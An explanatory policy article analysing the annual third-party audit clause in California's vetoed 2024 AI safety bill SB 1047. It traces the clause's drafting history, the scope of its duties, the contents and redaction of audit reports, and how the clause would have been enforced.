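# The annual independent audit requirement in California's SB 1047

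## What SB 1047 was and what it meant by an audit

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required every company that trained such a model to hire an outside auditor each year, starting January 1, 2026, to check whether the company had met the bill's safety duties. The company would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text sent to the governor, shows that the Assembly passed the final wording on August 28, 2024 and the Senate passed it a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, so no company ever had to commission an audit under it. CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a news outlet's record of the bill, lists it as failed.

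Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the proposal to February 7, 2024. In its announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the senator's office described the bill as a set of safety standards for developers of the most powerful systems and said the standards would not apply to startups with less powerful models. A later press release from his office lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern, all Democrats, as coauthors.

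In the California legislature, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047 had three, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024): the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their reasons for supporting the bill differed. Teri Olle, who directed Economic Security California Action, defended it mainly as a way to hold large technology companies to account, while the committee's analysis focused on catastrophe. Industry trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill.

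### Which models and developers the bill covered

The safety duties and the audit applied only to a company that trained a "covered model". Until 2027, a new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and that much computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer would make a reasonable estimate of the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own cheap data centers could not avoid the duties by citing its lower costs.

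At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. While computing costs more than that, any model past 10^26 operations also passes $100 million, so only the compute test matters. Once computing gets cheaper, the cost test becomes the deciding one and the smallest covered model grows. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without producing a covered model. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, could change the compute figure by regulation, and the old figure would stand until it did. The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which would be adjusted only for inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if models of this size became cheap to train and also proved dangerous, the Legislature might have to pass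 another law to cover them again.

In June 2024 the committee said the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. Its analysis described the models that would be subject to the audit duties as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

SB 1047 had a separate test for who was responsible for a fine-tuned model, meaning a finished model adjusted by training it on more data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became responsible for it as its developer. Below that threshold, the modified copy was a "covered model derivative" and the original developer remained responsible.

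The committee doubted that the original developer could meet that burden. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). It compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to shift after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. Someone else could change a model's behavior with very little training, and the original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety against all such changes made with up to nearly a third of the original compute.

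The enrolled text has a cost figure here that the June draft lacked. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave the cheap modifications that worried the committee in neither category. It is hard to tell whether the drafters intended this. Either way, the developer would have had to plan and test for the risks of fine-tuning before release.

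A company that only built an application on someone else's covered model did not count as a developer. Neither did a government body, because the duties applied to nongovernmental persons and organizations.

### What counted as a critical harm

The bill did not deal with biased hiring software, deepfakes or the ordinary errors of chatbots. Its duties concerned "critical harms", which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The California Legislature listed these:

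- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
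- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a larger software system to which the covered model had not materially contributed. An earlier draft had a much broader exclusion, covering any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee objected that this might exclude stabbings by an autonomous robot, because its maker could just as easily have stabbed the victims himself or herself.

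### The duties an auditor would have checked

Nearly all of a developer's safety duties were in one section of the enrolled text, Section 22603, and the audit covered that section alone. An auditor would have had no mandate over the bill's whistleblower protections, or over its rules for operators of large computing clusters, which were in other sections. Under Section 22603 a developer had to:

- put reasonable cybersecurity in place before training began, against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers;
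- be able to shut down promptly the training run, the model and every derivative under its control;
- write, publish in redacted form and follow a safety and security protocol;
- assess, before release or any use beyond training and evaluation, whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
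- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and to make it possible to trace the model's actions back to it;
- keep the model out of use and off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- report safety incidents, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is), to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

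Each year the developer also had to re-evaluate its safeguards and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. That statement was the company's own declaration, separate from the audit.

The safety and security protocol mattered most to an auditor. The bill defined it as the documented technical and organizational protocols that a developer uses to manage risk over a model's whole life, and compliance with them had to be a condition of training, operating or giving outsiders access to the model. The document had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how it would treat later modifications, when it would carry out a full shutdown and how it would change the protocol itself. It had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail that "a third party" could "readily ascertain" whether the developer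 had followed them. A developer whose protocol promised only to "test thoroughly" would have broken the law regardless of what tests it ran.

Some of these duties would have been easy to check, such as publishing the protocol and meeting the 72-hour deadline. Others depended on what counted as "reasonable" care or "unreasonable" risk, so the auditor would have had to use judgment. The bill's enforcement provisions gave some guidance on "reasonable care". The factors they listed included the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. No single factor was conclusive.

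### Compliance audits and model evaluations

The international standard ISO 19011 defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far an organization meets a set of criteria. ANSI, the American standards institute, distinguishes three kinds by who does the checking. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organization examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a carmaker inspects the factory that sells it brakes. In a third-party audit, an independent body with no direct relationship to either side does the examining. SB 1047 already included first-party checks in the yearly re-evaluation and the officer's signed statement, and the audit clause added a third-party check.

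That third party would have carried out a compliance audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses "compliance review" for a check on whether a company keeps to its own voluntary safety policy. It notes that "compliance audit" typically means a check on legal obligations, such as those the European Union's Digital Services Act places on certain online platforms. A model evaluation instead tests what a model can do or tends to do.

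Suppose a developer's protocol promises that before release five biologists will spend two weeks trying to get the model's help with making a biological weapon, and that a senior executive will review the results. An evaluator would run that test on the model. A compliance auditor would instead ask for the protocol, the test records and the executive's sign-off, and check whether five biologists took part, whether they tested the released version of the model or an earlier one, and whether the test was cut short when the launch date moved.

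A company that skips the test has failed to comply even if its model turns out to know nothing useful about pathogens, while running a weak test exactly as written counts as following the protocol, whatever the model can do. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews from "adequacy reviews", which examine whether the safety policy and the way a company carries it out are good enough for the risk. An audit under SB 1047 would have had elements of both. The law required protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked, so an auditor would have had to check not only whether the company had kept its promises but also whether those promises met the statute, which is at least partly a question of adequacy.

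An audit can include testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who want outside auditing to become normal for leading AI companies, define it in *Frontier AI Auditing* to include both verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and evaluation of a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that tests of a model are not enough for an audit, because risk also comes from a company's hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm without reaching the public. Someone who tests only the public product will learn little about a more dangerous system that the company keeps for its own staff. SB 1047 covered such systems, since its duties applied before internal use as well as before release.

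The reliability of an auditor's conclusion depends largely on the evidence behind it. Organization charts, board minutes and public statements are easy to hand over, but Homewood and colleagues warn that a review based only on them gives limited assurance of compliance. Internal process documents and approval emails are better, and interviews with staff can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The strongest evidence is technical, and includes system logs, evaluation results and tests that the reviewer runs. In the biologists' case, an auditor who distrusted the records could have repeated part of the test, and the bill's rule that records be detailed enough for others to repeat the test would have made that easier. But deeper access exposes trade secrets and security weaknesses to outsiders, and running a serious biological test takes expertise that an accounting firm is unlikely to have.

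Independence is harder to define. Under ISO's notes on the term, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, auditors can demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. ASQ, a professional body for quality management, is stricter and requires that a third-party auditor have no conflict of interest. Under SB 1047 the developer would have chosen and hired its auditor. This is common practice in financial auditing, but Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors may be too lenient with a large client they want to keep.

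An audit ends in a report, which Brundage and colleagues say should state the audit's scope, the degree of confidence it supports, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they hold, and recommendations. The conditions matter for AI because companies change their models constantly, and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to establish. The gap could have been wide under SB 1047, because an auditor who found no breach of Section 22603 would have been giving an opinion on a company's conduct, while many readers would have taken it as a verdict on the model.

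## February to July 2024: from optional accreditation to a certificate required before release

Under the final text of SB 1047, auditors would have reported on a developer's conduct. An earlier version, which stood for thirteen days in the summer of 2024, would have given them much more power by barring developers from releasing a covered model after 2027 without an auditor's certificate. The versions before that hardly required outside auditors. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August 2024, and the clause on auditors changed repeatedly over that period.

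### The Frontier Model Division and optional accreditation

From the start, the bill would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology. Developers would certify to the Division each year that they were complying with the law. The Division would review these certifications, publish a summary of its findings, and charge fees. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in an analysis for an April 2 hearing, described the Division as a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models.

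The June 5 version of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, required audits but did not require outside auditors. A developer had to make sure that its staff followed its safety and security protocol as written, including by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". A company could therefore have given the job to its own employees and decided that a third party was never appropriate. The bill did not specify how often the audits had to happen or what they had to cover, and it did not require anyone to write a report.

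The Division also had to set up an "optional" accreditation process. It could accredit third parties for three years at a time, with extensions, to certify that developers were following the best practices and standards the Division had issued. Developers did not have to hire these third parties, and the bill gave no legal benefit to developers they certified. Some companies might have paid for certification anyway, since it would have been useful evidence of care if the Attorney General later sued.

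A developer could also exempt itself from the audit duty by determining, before training a covered model, that the model would not have a hazardous capability. It could reach that conclusion if, for example, the model would be no more capable than an existing model that plainly lacked one. The developer then had to file a certification with the Division, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its decision. This "limited duty exemption" removed most of the bill's safety duties, including audits.

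### The June 18 amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) heard the bill on June 18. The Senate had already passed it by 32 votes to 1, without the certificate. The committee's amendments appeared in the version of June 20, and they made these changes:

- From January 1, 2028, a developer had to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited third-party auditor before using a covered model or a derivative, or making one available for commercial or public use.
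- From the same date, the developer had to include such a certificate in its yearly certification to the Division.
- The word "optional" disappeared from the accreditation scheme, which kept its three-year term.
- Accredited auditors would certify compliance with the safety duties in Section 22603 instead of the Division's best practices.
- The limited duty exemption disappeared, so every covered model would need a certificate.
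- The Division moved to the Government Operations Agency, where a new five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise it.

The committee also deleted the words "as appropriate" from the older audit duty, so a developer's audits now had to include some by third parties. This duty had no start date, so read literally, it would have required some kind of third-party audit well before 2028. The committee probably did not intend that, because its analysis gives 2028 as the start year for third-party audits.

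### How far an auditor could have blocked a release

Suppose a developer finished training a model in March 2028, using $150 million of computing power. It would have tested the model, put safeguards in place and hired an accredited auditor. Releasing the model without a certificate would have been unlawful, even if the model was harmless and no state official objected. Once it had the certificate, the developer could have released the model and would then have had 30 days to file its own sworn certification with the Division.

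The June text did not stop a developer that was refused a certificate from taking the same model to another accredited auditor, and it did not require the first auditor to tell the Division about the refusal. How effectively the requirement could block a release therefore depended on how many auditors the Division accredited and how similar their standards were. A sole accredited auditor could have vetoed every new covered model, but if there were ten, a developer would have needed to persuade only the most lenient. Each auditor would also have known that a refusal could prevent its client from launching a product, which is a stronger reason to be lenient than an auditor has when it only writes a critical report.

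The penalties for ignoring the requirement were moderate for the companies concerned. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation (up to $15 million in this example) and up to 30 percent for a later one (up to $45 million). A missing certificate alone would not have justified an injunction, which a court could grant only in response to death, injury, damage to or theft of property, or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee's summary applied the same limit to damages and shutdown orders.

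A company with a very profitable model might have chosen to pay a $15 million penalty. But a senior officer would have had to sign the yearly certification under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 no officer could truthfully have certified full compliance for a model that lacked a certificate. The officer's risk of a perjury charge was probably the better deterrent. It also applied to older models, because developers would have had to file every year that a model stayed in commercial or public use. A developer that released a model in 2027 would have needed a certificate for it by its first filing after the start of 2028.

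### What the auditor would have certified

The June text did not specify what the certificate had to contain or require a report to accompany it. The only guidance was in the accreditation clause, under which auditors would certify that developers met "their requirements under Section 22603". This would have been difficult to certify before a release. Some duties, such as reporting safety incidents, might not have arisen yet. The section also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so an auditor who certified compliance with all of it would have been vouching for the developer's conclusion that the model was safe enough to release.

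The bill required a developer to have the certificate "before using" the model and did not limit this to commercial or public use. But the same list of duties required the developer to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, which is hard to do without running it. The next subdivision banned only commercial and public use of dangerous models, so a court might well have read the certificate requirement the same way.

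Applying the requirement to updated models was a more practical difficulty. The requirement covered derivatives, including modified copies, as well as the original model. Under the June text, a developer that had already filed its own certification for the original did not have to file another for a derivative. There was no such exemption for the auditor's certificate, and no rule on how long a certificate lasted. A company that altered its model every few weeks would not have known whether it needed one certificate a year or a new one for each change.

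### Who would have chosen the auditors

Only auditors accredited by the Division could have issued certificates, and the Division would also have written the accreditation standards. This would have given the state a great deal of indirect control, since strict standards would have meant few auditors and slow releases, and loose ones would have made the certificate a formality. The bill contained no procedure for withdrawing accreditation early, so an auditor accredited in January 2028 could have kept that status until the end of 2030 without further review.

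The committee saw the danger in this concentration of power. Its amendments also allowed the Division to change the compute thresholds in the definition of a covered model, so one office would decide both which companies the law applied to and, in the committee's words, "how strictly to enforce compliance". The committee proposed the five-member board in response. The governor would appoint three members, subject to Senate confirmation, with one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. The committee hoped that this mix of perspectives would keep the Division's work fair and unbiased. However, the June text did not bar board members from holding a financial interest in the companies that the accredited auditors would examine, even though the board was meant to guard against bias. A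 later version of the bill enlarged the board to nine members.

Fees that developers paid to file their certifications would have funded the Division, including its accreditation work. The fees could not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Very few companies train models at this scale, so each might have paid a lot. If the Division cost $5 million a year and five developers filed, they would have paid an average of $1 million each, before paying their auditors. That is still small compared with a training run of more than $100 million. The greater weakness was that the Division could spend the fees only if the Legislature appropriated them.

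### The time allowed before 2028

January 2028 was about three and a half years after the hearing, but the board that was to supervise the Division would not have existed until January 1, 2026. That left two years to appoint the board's members, write accreditation standards, receive applications, approve auditors and give those auditors time to examine their first clients.

The bill set no deadline for opening the accreditation process. It had a fallback in case new compute thresholds were late, but none in case the Division had accredited nobody by 2028. If the Legislature had withheld the money, or the Division had been slow, developers would have needed a certificate that nobody could issue. Taken literally, the law would then have stopped every new release of a covered model, however careful its developer. The Attorney General probably would not have sued, but a company planning an expensive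 training run could hardly have relied on that.

### The committee's reasons

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a long analysis of its amendments, but gave the certificate only one short paragraph, which describes the change without arguing for it. The committee's general outlook is clearer from the opening of the analysis, which cites *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on June 2 by current and former employees of AI companies. They wrote that their companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own governance structures would not be enough to change this. The committee presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen the companies' weak obligations to share what they knew about AI's risks.

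That is a good reason for outside scrutiny, but a weaker one for requiring a certificate before release, because a published audit report or a state inspection would also reduce a company's control over what outsiders learn.

The committee came closer to arguing for the certificate when it opposed the limited duty exemption. It thought that a bill based on the danger of very large models should not let developers exempt some of those models by declaring them safe. It also argued that the remaining duties were "not onerous", partly because they broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If that was true, an audit would mostly have checked existing claims and caused an honest company few problems beyond cost and delay.

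The committee denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". This was correct in the narrow sense that no state official would have approved or rejected a model. But from 2028 a developer would have needed permission from a state-authorized private firm. California's smog checks work in much the same way. A private station tests the car, but the state licenses the station, and many owners cannot renew their registration without a passing result. Few drivers would care much about the difference between this and a state permit. The committee's denial fits the earlier versions of the bill better than the one it was proposing.

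### What industry opponents said

The industry's main letters from the spring predate the certificate and do not discuss auditors. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11 that the bill's certification requirements were "hopelessly unworkable". The association was referring to the developer's own determination, before training, that a model would be safe. It argued that nobody could know a model's capabilities at that stage, let alone what others might later do to it.

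On May 8 the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other groups sent a letter opposing the bill's April 30 version. They objected to the Frontier Model Division, whose remit they called ambiguous and overambitious. They wanted standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and ISO, the international standards body, to take precedence over the Division's. They worried about the security of trade secrets in the Division's files and preferred that companies keep the documents themselves. They also warned that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, but did not mention the fees meant to cover the Division's share.

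Several of these objections would have been stronger against the certificate. A state office writing its own accreditation standards could have departed from NIST's approach, directly affecting which models reached the market. Auditors would have needed to see the secrets that companies did not want to file with the state. And if a developer could not predict how others might modify its model, an auditor working from the developer's evidence could not have either.

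The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to test a model before they could claim the limited duty exemption, but had to claim the exemption before they could train the model. The committee quoted this complaint and abolished the exemption. This was not what the Chamber wanted, because developers could no longer use the exemption to avoid the safety duties and also faced a compulsory outside check.

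The certificate did not last long enough to attract much opposition of its own. The July 3 version of the bill replaced it and the accreditation scheme with a yearly audit that could not delay a release.

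## August 2024: a yearly audit and a published report

The yearly audit first appeared in the July 3, 2024 version of SB 1047, which deleted the certificate that developers would have needed from 2028. In that version, the audits would have started on January 1, 2028, and nobody would have had to publish the results. The August 19 version moved the start to January 1, 2026 and added the publication rules. CalMatters reproduces both versions with their deletions and additions. The Legislature did not change the audit clause again before passing the bill at the end of August.

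### The July version

The July text would have required a developer to hire an outside auditor each year to write a report with the same four parts as in the final bill. From 2028, the developer would have attached the latest report to its yearly sworn certification to the Frontier Model Division. Most people would have learned about the audits only through what the Division chose to include in its published summaries.

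The Division would have issued non-binding guidance on how to conduct audits instead of accrediting auditors, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on a website about the bill.

The July version also removed the older audit duty that had no start date, making it clear that developers would first need an outside auditor in 2028.

In June, Wiener had promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would keep working on the bill's enforcement provisions, whistleblower protections and new board, among other things. The committee's summary of those promises does not mention the certificate, so deleting it went beyond the changes the committee had announced.

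### Why the bill changed again in August

In an August 16 post, Wiener attributed that month's amendments to feedback from AI developers, startups and academics. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* (2024) reproduces the post and reports that critics had complained the Frontier Model Division would lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. The August version abolished the Division, and Pluribus News expected this change to make the bill cheaper.

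Cost probably mattered to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state. *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Campus Technology, 2024) reports that the committee approved the bill with significant amendments. Having developers pay for audits fits that concern, since the state does not have to employ anyone to examine the companies. But the bill still required the Government Operations Agency to write rules for auditors and house a nine-member board, and the August version deleted the developers' fees that would have covered such work.

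Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a more principled argument against the Division. In a July letter offering to support the bill if the Legislature amended it, the company asked for a shift from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. Pre-harm enforcement lets the state punish a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone gets hurt. Under a deterrence model, a company chooses its own precautions and pays heavily if it was careless and a disaster follows. Anthropic also wanted the bill to drop requirements it considered burdensome or counterproductive.

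The Division was one of Anthropic's main objections because it would have issued detailed guidance backed by pre-harm enforcement. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company thought this too rigid for such an early-stage technology. In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) was much more favorable to the bill but complained that some pre-harm enforcement remained in "auditing and GovOps". GovOps is the Government Operations Agency, which could now set binding requirements for private auditors.

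That complaint is partly right. If the agency told auditors to look for a particular kind of test, developers would soon feel obliged to run it, and the state would be prescribing safety methods through the auditors. But the audit also supports a deterrence model. A company fears liability only if somebody can prove what it did, and after a disaster its own records may be incomplete or self-serving. An outsider's report, written before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit, is much better evidence. Developers would also have had a good deal of freedom over methods, because they would have written the protocols that the auditors checked.

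The August version shifted its fines substantially toward deterring harm. The largest fines, which were based on the cost of the training compute, would now apply only to a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. In July they had applied to violations in general.

### Hiring the auditor

The audit clause is subdivision (e) of Section 22603 in the California Legislature's enrolled text. Its first paragraph requires the developer of a covered model to "annually retain a third-party auditor" that follows best practices to independently audit its compliance with the section. The developer would have chosen and, presumably, paid the auditor. No state official had to approve the choice, and the clause did not limit how many years a developer could use the same firm. The bill defines terms such as "model weight" and "person",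 but not "third-party", "independent" or "auditor". The agency's rules were supposed to address auditor independence.

The audit duty applied to the developer, so a company with three covered models could probably have hired one auditor to examine all of them. The duty began with training, because the bill defined a developer as someone who performs the initial training of a covered model, even if the model is never released to the public. The bill was less clear about when the duty ended. The yearly statement of compliance was due only while a model or its derivatives remained in commercial or public use, but the audit clause had no such limit. Read literally, it would have required a company that withdrew its only covered model in 2027 to keep hiring auditors indefinitely, which looks like an oversight.

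The audit clause is part of Section 22603, so the second year's auditor would have had to check how the developer handled the first year's audit. This would have included checking whether the developer gave the auditor proper access and published the report as the law required.

The second paragraph required auditors to follow the agency's regulations, but it cited the Government Code subdivision on compute thresholds instead of the next one, which contained the rules for audits. A court would almost certainly have corrected the mistake, since the correct subdivision referred to the audit clause by number.

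### Access to unredacted material

The third paragraph gave auditors access to unredacted materials "as necessary" to meet their obligations, because they could not have conducted the audit from the redacted public copy of the protocol alone.

The clause did not specify who would decide what was necessary. An auditor checking a biological weapons test would want the full protocol, the test records and perhaps staff messages about the results. The developer might hand over the protocol and records but call the messages unnecessary. "Materials" certainly includes documents, but probably not interviews with employees or a chance to run the model. An auditor could have asked for these in the contract, and the agency could perhaps have required them by regulation.

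An auditor could not have compelled anyone to hand over anything. But refusing necessary access would have violated Section 22603, and the auditor would have had to list the violation in the report. That would have given a developer a fairly good reason to cooperate, provided the auditor was willing to report the refusal.

### The four parts of the report

The auditor's report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply with Section 22603;
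- any instances of noncompliance that the auditor identified, with any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The bill did not require an overall verdict on whether the developer had complied. In a financial audit, readers usually turn first to the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The auditor also did not have to state how much confidence the evidence supported, which Brundage and colleagues consider an essential part of an audit report. Two SB 1047 reports could both have found no violations after very different amounts of work, and a reader might have struggled to tell which was more thorough.

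Section 22603 required a developer to designate senior people to be responsible for compliance. In the part on internal controls, the auditor also had to assess whether those people had any power. If a company named a vice president as head of compliance and the chief executive overruled that person before every launch, the company would arguably have met its own duty, but the auditor would still have had to describe the problem.

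The bill did not require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or even reply to them, but ignoring them would have been risky. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care was to consider the quality and rigor of its "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management" of the risks. If the developer had received a recommendation in 2026 and ignored it until an accident in 2028, its management of the risks would have looked very bad.

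The developer had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available for commercial, public or "foreseeably public" use, plus five years. If a company released a model in March 2026 and withdrew it in June 2029, it would have had to keep the reports until June 2034. A company that published its model's weights for anyone to download could never fully withdraw the model, so it might have had to keep the reports forever. The rule is hard to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the audit covered such models but the retention period depended on availability.

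### Would the reports have been public?

The developer would have had to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of the report and send the same copy to the Attorney General. It could have made redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential.

The bill did not permit developers to redact a finding just because it was embarrassing. Suppose an auditor found that only three of the five biologists promised in the developer's protocol took part in a two-week test, and that those three still got the model to give useful steps toward making a pathogen. The company should redact the steps for public safety, and it could probably also redact technical details of an unreleased model. It would have much more trouble justifying redacting the fact that two biologists were missing.

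Trade secrets would have been the most flexible of the permitted grounds. The bill used the definition in California's Civil Code, which covers information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Much of what an AI company knows about training and testing its models fits that description. The published reports might therefore have been fairly complete on management and internal controls but full of gaps on the tests themselves.

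The developer would have made the redactions without needing anyone's approval in advance. The bill gave the auditor no right to publish the full text or object to a particular cut. This is a serious weakness, because the company with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to redact too much. But the Attorney General could have requested the unredacted report and compared the two versions. The following year's auditor would also have had to check the redactions, because the limits on them were part of Section 22603. An employee with reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking those limits could have told the Attorney General, and the bill's whistleblower provisions would have protected that employee from retaliation.

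The bill exempted reports disclosed to the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act, the law under which anyone can request state documents, so a journalist could not have obtained the full report from the state by asking for it. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access. The Legislature wrote that unredacted reports might contain proprietary information, or information about models that could threaten public safety. Without the exemption, a company would have had good reason to fear that anything it showed its auditor might reach its competitors through the Attorney General's files.

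Under the July version of the bill, the Frontier Model Division would have had to review developers' certifications, with the audit reports attached. The August version removed both the Division and that duty. The Attorney General could have requested the full reports but would not have had to read them. The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue audit rules every year, but it would not have received copies of the reports under the audit clause, so it might have had to rely on the redacted versions on developers' websites. Much of the work of spotting bad reports would have fallen to journalists, researchers and rival companies.

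The clause also set no deadline for publication. Other parts of the section had deadlines, such as 30 days to publish an updated protocol after a material change. For the audit, the only timing requirement was that the developer hire an auditor every year. A company that hired one in December 2026 could have argued that it had met its duty for the year, even if the report came out late in 2027. The agency might have set a deadline in its rules, but those rules were mainly for auditors, and the developer had to publish the report.

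### Whether a bad report could have stopped a release

The bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous models depended on the risk a model actually posed, not on an auditor's conclusions. Inside Global Tech's legal summary describes the ban as applying when unreasonable risks "are found", which could give the impression that an auditor's finding would trigger it.

If an auditor had reported in October 2026 that a developer cut short the tests in its protocol, the audit clause would not have required the developer to delay a model release planned for November. The developer could have released the model without first correcting the problems, commissioning a second audit or publishing the report. Because the audit was annual and not tied to launch dates, a model released just after one audit could have been in use for most of a year before an auditor looked at it.

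The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the November release, and the August amendments strengthened the state's position in one respect. The July text allowed injunctions only for a model that had already caused harm or that posed an imminent threat. The August text deleted that condition, so the Attorney General could have sought an injunction over a breach of Section 22603 before any harm occurred. But the amendments also deleted the explicit mention of orders to modify, shut down or delete a model. An outside expert's signed report describing the skipped tests would have been very useful evidence. A judge would still have had to agree, and might well have ordered the developer to finish the tests without blocking the release.

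The same applied to a developer that refused to hire an auditor. A missing audit was unlikely by itself to cause a death or an imminent threat, so the Attorney General probably could not have obtained the large fines. The realistic option was to ask a court to order the company to hire an auditor.

The bill also had no safe harbor for developers that passed the audit. It listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, and audit results were not among them.

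### Whether the auditor would have had to judge reasonable care

Several of the duties in Section 22603 depended on reasonable care, so an auditor who had to write a detailed assessment of the steps taken to comply with them would almost certainly have had to consider whether those steps were good enough.

The August amendments changed what the auditor would have been judging. The July version of the bill required the developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model, and to name specific tests and the results that would support that assurance. An auditor could have compared the actual results with those named in the protocol. The August version required the protocol to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, and a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether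 the model was too dangerous, but the protocol no longer had to name the results that would count as a pass.

This made the auditor's task easier in one way, because a developer could now meet the standard by being careful, even if something still went wrong. But it also took away a fairly objective standard. Suppose the developer runs its two-week test with five biologists exactly as promised, while its main competitors each use twenty specialists for three months. The developer has followed its protocol, but whether the protocol "takes reasonable care" is a separate question, and the bill made competitors' practices relevant to it. The auditor would have had to decide whether the much smaller test was careless or just cost less.

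This comparison would have been especially difficult in the first year, when developers would have been publishing their protocols under the law for the first time, possibly with the most useful details redacted. An auditor with several clients would have known more, but could not have freely quoted one client's secrets in a report on another.

The report had to include instances of noncompliance that the auditor had "identified". An auditor who wanted to avoid trouble could have described the five biologists and the two weeks in detail, identified no violation, and left the question of reasonable care to the courts. The law would therefore have put much more pressure on auditors to form a view than to publish an unwelcome one.

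### The developer's own statement of compliance

The audit report is easy to confuse with the statement of compliance, which the same section also required every year.

| | Audit report | Statement of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The outside auditor | The developer |
| Who signs it | The lead auditor | The chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Timing | A new audit each year, with no publication deadline | Yearly while the model is in commercial or public use, and within 30 days of a new model's first release or use beyond testing |
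| Main subject | The developer's conduct and internal controls | The harms the model could cause, and how the officer checked compliance |
| Who receives it | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions | The Attorney General |

In the statement, the developer had to assess the critical harms that its model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if everyone followed it. The auditor's report did not have to address the model's dangers so directly. The signing officer also had to describe the materials and tests behind the statement and give contact details for any third parties the officer had relied on, which could have included the auditor.

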